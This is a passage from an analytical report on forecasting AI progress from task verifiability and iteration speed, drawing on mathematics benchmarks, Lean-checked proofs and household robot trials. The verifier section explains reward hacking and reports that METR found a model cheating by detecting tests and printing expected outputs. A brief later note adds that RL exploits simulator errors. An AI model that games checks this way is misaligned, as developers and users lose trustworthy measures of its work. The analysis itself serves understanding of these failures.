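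To apply any of this, a forecaster has to know where one kind of task ends and another begins, which is not always clear beforehand. Rotating a flat shape and rotating a solid one look like the same kind of task, as do adding whole numbers and adding fractions, but which was easier differed between models and people. Closing a pop-up that moves and closing one that stays still look even more alike. A task's name, or the profession it belongs to, is a poor guide to these divisions. A forecaster has to look at what the task demands of the system, then test the system on a few examples.

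## Verifiability: whether attempts can be scored automatically

Narayanan preferred ordinary limits to Moravec's paradox, and one of those limits was feedback, which comes quickly for chess games but not for legal arguments. Other researchers have turned this contrast into a rule for forecasting from a task's verifiability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and accurately an attempt can be scored. A forecaster who uses the rule doesn't need to know how hard the task is for people or how long ago the skill evolved. The rule suits current systems because reinforcement learning (RL) depends on such scores.

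### Solving and checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve because the player must try many candidates, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, can require searching hundreds of websites, but anyone can check a proposed answer directly. Wei's largest example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but which he says any layperson can quickly check. This overstates how easy the site is to check, because a layperson can see that photographs load, but not that passwords are safe or that the site will cope with ten million visitors.

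For some tasks, checking an answer takes about as long as producing it. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing program. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can be slower than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

Training depends on how accurate a check is and how little effort it takes, not really on the difference in effort between solving a task and checking the answer, which Wei calls "asymmetry of verification". Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is no easier than computing it, but a computer can do it almost instantly, so it can score a model's additions by the million. The conditions that Wei goes on to list all concern the accuracy of the check or the effort it takes.

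### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training a system on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability. He adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The table pairs his five conditions for verifiability with tasks that fail them.

| Condition | Meaning | A task that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Writing a moving poem |
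| Fast checks | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Designing a healthier diet |
| Many checks at once | Checks can run side by side | Adjusting an observatory's only telescope |
| Low noise | The score follows the quality of the solution closely | Writing a program that has only two tests |
| Graded scores | It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem | Proving a theorem, where a proof is valid or it isn't |

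Wei justifies the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when all five conditions hold, because the training software can then make many adjustments, each based on plenty of information. He uses "proportional" loosely, though. He gives no unit for verifiability and no weights for the five conditions, so two forecasters could rank the same tasks differently and both claim to be applying his law.

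In his short essay *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy draws a similar rule from the history of computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could specify the procedure, as with typing and bookkeeping. Programmers now specify an objective instead, and training searches for a neural network that meets it, so Karpathy thinks the best predictor is whether a machine can practise the task. The practice environment must be resettable, so the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

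Karpathy's resetting condition is a useful addition to Wei's list. A lawyer can't rerun a trial before the same jury, even if the verdict is clear. Efficiency depends partly on how long each attempt takes, which is a serious problem for physical tasks. But Karpathy's three conditions don't require the automatic score to be accurate, so a task with a bad scoring program could meet all of them.

Karpathy expects slower progress on tasks that fail these conditions, because that progress depends on imitation or on skills carrying over from other training. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports Karpathy's later view that everything is automatable in the end and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. The claim about order is more useful to forecasters and easier to test.

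### Preparing the check in advance

Some tasks that look uncheckable can be checked once someone has prepared a way to do it. Marking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, but laborious if the marker has to solve the problem first. Reading a program to see if it is correct is tedious, but good test cases can check it in seconds. Wei points out that this preparation is done once and then works for any number of attempts. It may still be incomplete. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but a correct answer may not be on it.

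In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes a programming task that comes with its own tests from a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The tests let a system check its work on the problem someone wants solved. An answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved, so practising on them is worthwhile only if the skill transfers to new ones. A model can therefore train on checkable problems and then be used on problems where neither it nor its user can check the result.

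Research mathematicians publish proofs in ordinary language, which take experts a great deal of work to check, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes the check automatic. A small part of Lean called the kernel tests every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

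Checking a proof automatically in Lean shifts work to the proof's author. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library.

Most software tests are much less complete than a logical kernel. The programmer Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write identical tests for the same system. A test suite reflects one person's idea of what the program should do, and a model trained against it learns that idea, including its gaps.

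### When a score teaches nothing

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the task, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same problem if they all get the same score.

Suppose a group has *n* attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. They all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of getting some successes and some failures is:

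P(signal) = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For groups of 16 attempts, the formula gives these values:

| Pass rate (*p*) | Chance that the group gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, only about one group in 63 gives the model a useful comparison to learn from, so the developer needs about 1,000 attempts to get one. Larger groups don't reduce this number, because finding a rare success takes about the same number of attempts however they are grouped. If the pass rate is one in a million, a useful comparison takes about a million attempts, and if it is zero, no amount of practice helps. Even if Lean correctly rejected a billion bad proofs of a conjecture, the model would learn nothing from them.

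Developers can get around this by starting with easier versions of the problem, by first training the model to imitate good solutions so that more attempts pass, or by giving partial credit so that failed attempts still differ in score. Wei's condition about graded scores matters because such scores make partial credit possible. He concedes that most benchmarks don't meet the condition and suggests averaging yes-or-no scores over many examples. That gives a graded measure of the system as a whole, but 16 failed attempts at one problem still get the same score.

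A forecaster can apply this by running a current system on the task a few hundred times. If it occasionally succeeds and a program can score the results, RL has successful attempts to reinforce. If it never succeeds, verifiability alone is a poor reason to expect mastery soon.

### When the verifier is wrong

Now suppose the verifier makes mistakes. It accepts every right attempt, but it also accepts 2% of the wrong ones. That sounds accurate. If only 1% of attempts are right, though, the share of rewarded attempts that deserve it is:

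0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the system's pass rate on a task is 1%, about two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. If its pass rate is 50%, about 98% of rewarded attempts are right. So a verifier that works well for a task the system has half mastered can be nearly useless for one it is just starting to learn. On a problem the system can't solve at all, every reward goes to a wrong answer, and a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of receiving at least one.

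How much damage this does depends on which wrong attempts are accepted. If they are accepted at random, a wrong attempt is rewarded 2% of the time and a right one always is, so training still favours right answers on average and the errors mostly slow it down. But if the accepted 2% all use the same trick, such as detecting the test and printing the expected output, that trick is rewarded every time, just as an honest solution is. In the example, the trick also starts out twice as common as honest solutions. RL will reinforce both, and the model may well come to favour the trick if it is easier to learn. This is reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol was of this general kind, though METR saw it in tests and couldn't observe how the model had learned it.

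A verifier used for training has to meet a higher standard than one used occasionally, because the system makes millions of attempts and training pushes it to exploit any weakness in the verifier. A teacher's marking scheme, by contrast, only has to handle the mistakes students usually make.

The checking of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, gives an idea of how much work a trustworthy verdict can take. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it (Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics) after volunteers had established four things:

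- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the real one, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is identical to Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs, which ran on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

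Two of these concern the question that the proof answers. Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, it can't confirm that the claim correctly states the famous problem. Left to Solve, a website that sends volunteers' AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site's own records include valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean.

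Answer keys can also contain errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected release in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If specialists make this many mistakes in a few hundred problems, a developer who generates hundreds of thousands of practice problems should expect many too.

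### The record in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Wei's law. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on school word problems, which delighted the researchers even though a group of children aged nine to twelve scored slightly higher, at 60%. Mint attributes the progress since then partly to answers being either right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

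Improvement on the hardest problems has been faster still. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* classes as research-level mathematics, had a best score of about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores come from different sets, 50 original problems and 43 corrected ones, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. If errors had made 42% of the original problems unanswerable, a perfect model would still have scored 58%. OpenAI supports the benchmark, which is a reason to want other evidence as well.

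Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and keeps improving on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. This problem meets all five conditions. A program can instantly check whether the small hexagons fit and then measure the large one. Since a smaller outer hexagon is always better, even two poor solutions can be ranked. AlphaEvolve has produced several mathematical results and some improvements to Google's operations.

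AlphaEvolve is a slightly different case from the one the law describes, because a reliable verifier helps here without any further training. Wei describes it as guess-and-check aimed at a single problem, and notes that it doesn't matter whether the system can handle new problems, because that one problem is all anyone wants solved. If a system succeeds on average once in 100 attempts and a program can recognise a success, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one. The user pays for 300 attempts and keeps one that worked, which they couldn't identify without the verifier.

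Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses the same principle for proofs. It writes a proof in Lean, gets back any errors and tries again. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Much of this success came from the basic loop of writing and checking. A much simpler agent that only alternated between a language model and Lean also solved all nine when the researchers later tried it on them, although the hardest cost more.

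In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) judged that by December 2026 the leading systems had become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. We would expect this progress if Wei's law holds, but also if developers had simply put more effort into mathematics than into other subjects. The history of AI progress in mathematics alone can't separate the two explanations.

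### Checkable problems that stayed hard

AI systems have not mastered every task that can be checked automatically. Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of questions that specialists wrote across many academic subjects, with an answer key for automatic marking. In September 2026 the best score on it was 61.4%, while the best score on Tier 4 was nearly perfect. Part of the shortfall may come from errors in the key, as there were in FrontierMath. Many of the questions may also depend on obscure facts, and practice improves a model's reasoning but can't supply facts missing from its training. Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build an RL environment, but this exam suggests that the first doesn't always allow the second. The answer key covers only the existing questions, and a specialist has to write each new one for practice. Lean, by contrast, can check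 attempts at any theorem that someone states, including theorems nobody has proved.

Open problems are a harder test. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

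Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five solved problems. Astra solved one of the five in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but two others only once in three attempts. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra had to write everything in Lean, which makes these results look worse than they would in ordinary mathematics, since it may have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

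Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, only weeks later, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from the more than 700 papers by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October. The count can't be compared with Astra's 2, because it isn't a model's score under the benchmark's rules. But it does show that at least a quarter of the problems were solvable all along. Solutions to them were just as checkable in August as in October, so verifiability can't explain why they weren't solved earlier.

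In a similar but larger case, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, roughly 6% of all the problems attempted. They put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, whereas Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 problems, or 34%. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of them had a Lean proof.

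A model that solves 6% of 4,000 important open problems is extraordinary, but a forecaster who knew only that the problems were mathematical, and so checkable in principle, could not have predicted which ones it would solve. A finer measure of verifiability might predict this somewhat better. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mainly in fields where Lean already had a well-developed library, which made proofs easier to write and check. It also succeeded mostly on problems that split into smaller parts, which give a system more chances to check its progress.

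### The missing comparison

Wei supports his law with the observation that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, because a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. This badly weakens his first observation as evidence, since the law compares tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are hard to check. If nearly every benchmark is easy to check, their history shows that AI has improved quickly at such tasks but includes almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. AI could have improved just as quickly at giving advice or writing history without the benchmarks showing it.

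Announced results suffer from a different kind of selection. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The paper's benchmark addresses this by fixing its 68 problems in advance and reporting every result. For its October release, OpenAI reported that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, but it did not list the ones the model failed to solve, which would be as useful to a forecaster as the solutions.

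The Riemann Hypothesis is less open to the objection that AI's successes were singled out afterwards. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could reasonably suspect earlier successes were famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named this one in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of very capable AI. He is right about that, but it is a single case, and an expert mathematician steered the work before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him. Because the problem is as checkable as a problem can be, it also provides no evidence about how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check.

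A fair test of Wei's law would compare progress over the same period on tasks that can be checked automatically and tasks that can't, with human experts judging the second group. It would also account for how much training developers had devoted to each. The closest evidence so far is METR's finding that performance dropped when it judged the work as a whole and not only by automatic tests. This fits Wei's law, but any tougher standard would lower the scores, even one that a program could apply. Models also learn tasks that have no automatic check, through transfer from other tasks and through scores from other models. If those methods work well enough, the gap the law predicts could be small.

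### "Possible to solve"

Wei states that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, but the statement has no deadline and doesn't define "possible". This makes it very hard to refute. If AI fails at a task that is easy to verify, a defender can answer that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later.

Cryptography shows the difficulty. Much of the internet's security relies on nobody knowing a practical way for ordinary computers to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, so the task has an agreed answer and fast, noiseless checks, any number of which can run at once. It lacks graded scores, because checking a wrong pair doesn't show how close it was. Mathematicians have not proved that a fast method is impossible, so if AI never finds one, nobody will know whether the law failed or the task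 was outside its scope. The same is true of the "NP-complete" problems mentioned earlier, whose solutions are by definition quick to check.

Wei does make one prediction with a rough date. He believes that within a few years of 2025, AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. That is better, but any failure could still be excused by calling the problem unsolvable, unless there is an independent test of solvability. The simplest test is whether people can already do the task. A forecaster could predict, for example, that if competent people do a task routinely, a program can score it accurately with little compute, and current systems succeed at least once in 100 attempts, AI will master it within three years. Wei doesn't give these numbers, but a prediction in this form could be wrong. It would cover most routine programming and leave out the 3,600 or so problems on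 which OpenAI's model reported no result, because nobody knows which of those have a solution that anyone could find.

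## Iteration speed and the case of physical tasks

Some tasks are easy to score, but nobody can practise them millions of times. A researcher can score a new diet with blood tests, but the results take a few years. A robot's attempt to open a door is even easier to score, because the door ends up either open or shut. But each attempt takes a minute and occupies an expensive machine, and someone has to shut the door before the next one.

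Iteration speed is the number of scored attempts a system can make in a given time, including parallel ones. Wei's conditions for verifiability partly cover it, since they require fast checks that can run in parallel, but they leave out how long each attempt takes. Wei still calls iteration speed the reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. This explanation competes with the evolutionary argument, according to which AI systems master seeing and moving late because natural selection has had so long to perfect them.

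### Counting attempts

Suppose an attempt takes *a* seconds, resetting everything for the next one takes *r* seconds, and the score arrives after a further delay of *d* seconds. If each machine or test site stays occupied until its score arrives, *N* of them produce:

scored attempts per day = *N* × 86,400 ÷ (*a* + *r* + *d*)

Three invented cases give an idea of the range.

| Task | Time per scored attempt | Number in parallel | Scored attempts per day |
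|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program and running its tests | 30 seconds | 10,000 | 28.8 million |
| Folding a shirt with a robot | 5 minutes | 100 | 28,800 |
| Testing a diet in a clinical trial | 2 years | 1,000 | About 1.4 |

The programs produce 1,000 times as many scores as the robots and about 20 million times as many as the diet trials.

Even an average of 1.4 results a day overstates how quickly a system could learn from the diet trials, because all 1,000 results arrive together at the end of the two years. RL works in rounds, and each round needs the scores from the previous one. Running a million trials in parallel would raise the average to about 1,400 a day, but a decade would still allow only five rounds. Extra equipment allows more attempts per round but doesn't shorten the delay.

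Cost and danger can keep the number of attempts far below what the formula gives. If the robots handle wine glasses instead of shirts and break a $5 glass in one attempt out of ten, 28,800 attempts a day would cost $14,400 in broken glass. A driverless car could learn a lot from collisions, but no developer can let it crash on public roads to learn.

The number of attempts a system needs depends heavily on its initial pass rate. Suppose it needs 10,000 successes to learn a task (the number is arbitrary). At a pass rate of 0.1%, that takes 10 million attempts, or about 8 hours for the programs, 347 days for the robots and 20,000 years for the diets. At a pass rate of 50%, it takes 20,000 attempts, or about one minute, 17 hours and 40 years respectively. Real training would go faster than the 0.1% figures suggest, because the pass rate rises as the system learns. But for a robotics company,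 starting at 50% instead of 0.1% saves as much time as buying 500 times as many robots.

Learning speed also depends on how much information each score provides. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit, and at a pass rate of 0.1% it carries only about 0.01 bits on average, because nearly every mark is a predictable fail. A score for partial progress provides more information, and a demonstration provides far more still. If a person steers a robot for five minutes at 50 commands a second, the recording contains 15,000 examples of what to do next. Diet trials also provide information slowly, because people differ so much that each trial needs many volunteers to produce one trustworthy score.

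### Ways around slow practice

Robotics companies therefore try hard to avoid learning by trial and error on real machines. One way is simulation, in which a physics program calculates what happens when a motor turns or a foot lands. Simulated robots reset instantly, and their falls break nothing. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, trained its whole-body controller, the software that coordinates the robot's movements, entirely in simulation. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, more than 200,000 simulated environments ran in parallel, and the controller then transferred directly to real robots. Even if each simulation ran no faster than real life, one hour would give the controller nearly 23 years of practice.

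No simulator models friction, weight or motor lag exactly, and RL will exploit these errors just as it exploits weak software tests. A simulated robot may learn a way of walking that works only in simulation. Figure used a common remedy called domain randomisation, which varies the physics between simulated environments so that the controller has to cope with all of them. The controller should then also cope with the real world, provided that real physics falls within the range it was trained on.

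The remedy works well for a foot on a floor, because a few numbers describe the contact. A shirt is much harder because it bends everywhere, its layers slide over each other or stick, and a small difference in where the gripper takes hold changes how it all falls. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots' abilities for Epoch AI, observe that simulation transfers to reality more reliably for navigation than for manipulation (handling objects). They also note that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

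Human demonstrations are another way to raise the starting pass rate. An operator can steer a robot through the task, but this is slow. People can also film themselves doing chores, which requires no robot or operator. Figure collects such videos through a smartphone app and wearable cameras. According to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, more than 86,000 people take part each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second. That is around 50,000 hours a day, whereas 100 robots working around the clock would record 2,400.

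Video doesn't record forces or motor commands, so a model that learns from it has to infer how the robot could produce the same result. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes by following spoken instructions. Navigation is an easy case, though, because the model only has to choose a direction and a speed.

Companies can also pool data from many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops models for controlling robots, measured how much this helped its model π0.5 by leaving out one source of data at a time. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. Physical Intelligence published these results:

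| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Instructions followed with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 80% |
| Without the earlier collection from other kinds of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Without fixed robots placed in many other homes | 57% | 33% |

Web data made almost no difference to success with familiar objects, but it helped the robot identify unfamiliar ones. Data from many homes mattered most in both columns, even though it came from robots that, unlike the one tested, could not move around. Counting a robot's own attempts at a task therefore gives a poor estimate of how much relevant experience it has.

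Models pretrained on images and text can sometimes work out how to handle objects as well as identify them. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated puzzles in which the obvious method fails. For example, a robot has to push a bank card lying flat on a table to the edge before it can grip it. GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the tasks, succeeded about three times as often as the best robot model, which had been trained on human demonstrations. But Astra succeeded about a fifth less often when small changes to the scene blocked the original solution. The benchmark favours a model that reasons well, because it was designed to require reasoning and includes only 50 demonstrations for each task used in training.

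Robots also practise by RL in the real world, and the results can be reused. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how the company used RL to train separate specialist models to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, then trained one general model on recordings of their practice. The general model matched the specialists' success rates and sometimes worked faster. Slow practice is a smaller obstacle if a company doesn't have to repeat it for each new model.

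### Household robots in late 2026

Robotics companies publish a lot of video. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoid robots tidy a bedroom together in two minutes. The video shows that the robots can do the task at least once, but not how often they succeed. Measuring a success rate requires a trial in which someone sets the task and the conditions for passing in advance and then counts every attempt.

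Figure ran such a trial for its model Helix 2.5, which it released in September 2026. It took a robot to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

- **Tidying a living room:** the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
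- **Folding towels:** the four corners of each towel had to meet to within an inch, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- **Making a bed:** the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth and a limit of one minute per pillow and per side.

Attempts received no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure also tested a second model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on human video. It succeeded in about 9% of attempts (Леви gives 8.3%).

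The company calls this a "zero-shot" result. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service, points out that the robot had trained on all three chores in other places, and only the homes and objects were new. The robot was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, though this was well within the limit. More encouragingly, the same video shows the robot failing to grasp an object, then changing its angle and trying again without help.

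A 56% success rate on whole chores understates the robot's skill at individual steps. If the living-room attempts succeeded at the average rate, and each of 14 toys was an independent risk, the robot handled about 96% of toys correctly. As a product, though, it is less reliable than 56% suggests, because an owner who asked for three such chores would get all three done only about 18% of the time. With 420 attempts, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home are not independent. A larger worry is that Figure chose the chores and counted the successes itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures have not been independently peer reviewed.

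Physical Intelligence has at least tried tasks that somebody else chose. They come from a set of "olympic" challenges for humanoids that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he thought home robots were 15 years away. Some of the tasks look trivial to a person. Opening a dog-waste bag, for instance, requires rubbing the opening apart between the fingertips, and Holson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he wasn't sure most robot hands could do this.

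Within months, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) claimed gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver in the other two. The robots were physically unable to do the remaining gold tasks. For example, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. Across the tasks they attempted, the robots averaged a 52% success rate and completed an average of 72% of the steps.

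Physical Intelligence had trained its model on each task, with less than nine hours of data for most. A standard vision-language model given the same training, but without the company's earlier robot data, succeeded at none and made 9% progress. General knowledge from the web was therefore not enough for these tasks, despite what Astra can do with a simulated bank card. Rivière and Denain add that the robot was about five times slower than a person with the key, and that nobody demonstrated it on a different lock. The 52% here is not comparable to Figure's 56%, because it is for difficult movements in a familiar setting, while Figure's is for easier movements in unfamiliar homes.

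In April 2026 Physical Intelligence reported some transfer to new tasks and new robot bodies. Its model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms on which no laundry data had been collected. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the success rate as 80%. Human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots did about as well on their first attempts at folding with those arms. *π0.7* (2026), the accompanying paper, says that the robot folded laundry "without seeing the task before". This is true of that robot, but the model had already learned folding on a smaller one.

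The model also cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, though the company had collected no demonstrations of the full task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% without guidance and 95% when people gave the model step-by-step instructions. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material from a public dataset. The company later trained a second model to give the instructions in place of a person. Exame adds that π0.7 can't carry out a long task, such as making toast from start to finish, from a single command, and that such claims are hard for outsiders to check because there are no standard benchmarks.

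Robots have had more measured trials at laundry than at any other chore, and their success rates fall as conditions become more varied. The table includes figures that Rivière and Denain collected from Physical Intelligence and from DYNA Robotics, which folds laundry for businesses.

| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins (DYNA) | One type of item, over 850 in a 24-hour run without human help | 99.4% success |
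| Folding towels (DYNA) | Over 200,000 for ten commercial clients in three months | 99% accepted |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | A robot trained on the task | 95% success |
| Folding jeans and other hard items (Physical Intelligence) | A robot trained on the task | 75% success |
| Folding T-shirts (π0.7) | Arms with no laundry data | 80% success |
| Towels, toys and beds (Figure) | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% success |

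Companies are already selling robots based on such results, but with safeguards. The firm 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners can schedule a human expert to supervise the robot remotely when a task is too complicated for it. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data and adapt a model to their own robots, so even the newest models still need adapting for some jobs.

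### Walking, flying and driving

Robots that only have to navigate are much further along. Rivière and Denain's survey, which excluded scripted and remote-controlled machines, found autonomous robots that carry goods around warehouses, deliver food in several cities and inspect underwater cables. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Delivery drones operate in small zones of a few American cities, and practitioners call them highly reliable. Wheeled delivery robots are also reliable, though they occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road.

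For humanoids, the evidence on walking is mostly demonstrations. The Chinese company Unitree showed one walking in snow at −47°C for several hours, which is impressive but doesn't measure how often the robot falls. The measured trial in 30 homes is somewhat better evidence, because Figure's robots walked during it and a fall would presumably have counted as a failure. An earlier Figure model also worked in a BMW factory for ten months, in an area where BMW had added safety barriers. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. This shows that the robot could sustain the work, but the count doesn't include failed attempts.

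Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and Rivière and Denain describe the deployment of self-driving cars as widespread. They note that commercial navigation robots still work within geographical limits and sometimes under human monitoring. The most mature example is in remote mines, where Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks that run continuously with very little human oversight. Regular service is better evidence of mastery than a staged drive, but a forecaster would also want to know how often self-driving cars crash or need human help, and on which roads.

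Demonstrations of driving are easy to collect, because anyone can put a camera on a car with a competent driver. But data on failures is scarce, since serious crashes are rare and developers may not cause them to collect data. They have to wait a long time for dangerous situations or simulate them, and it is far easier to simulate another car's position than what its driver will do next. This may be one reason Waymo took so many years to get from its first tests on public roads to a taxi service.

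### The age of a skill or the speed of practice

The evolutionary argument and the iteration-speed argument both imply that AI will master software before plumbing, so that order doesn't favor either argument over the other. The cases in this table are more useful for comparing them.

| Task | If the skill's age decides | If iteration speed decides | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Late | Early, because it simulates well | Ahead of most work with the hands |
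| Flying a drone | Unclear | Early, because it simulates well | In commercial use in small zones |
| Folding varied clothes | Late | Late, because cloth simulates badly | Reasonable in tests, not in general use |
| Folding identical napkins | Late | Earlier, because real practice is quick and safe | In commercial use |
| Long-run business strategy | Early | Late, because results take years | Not known |

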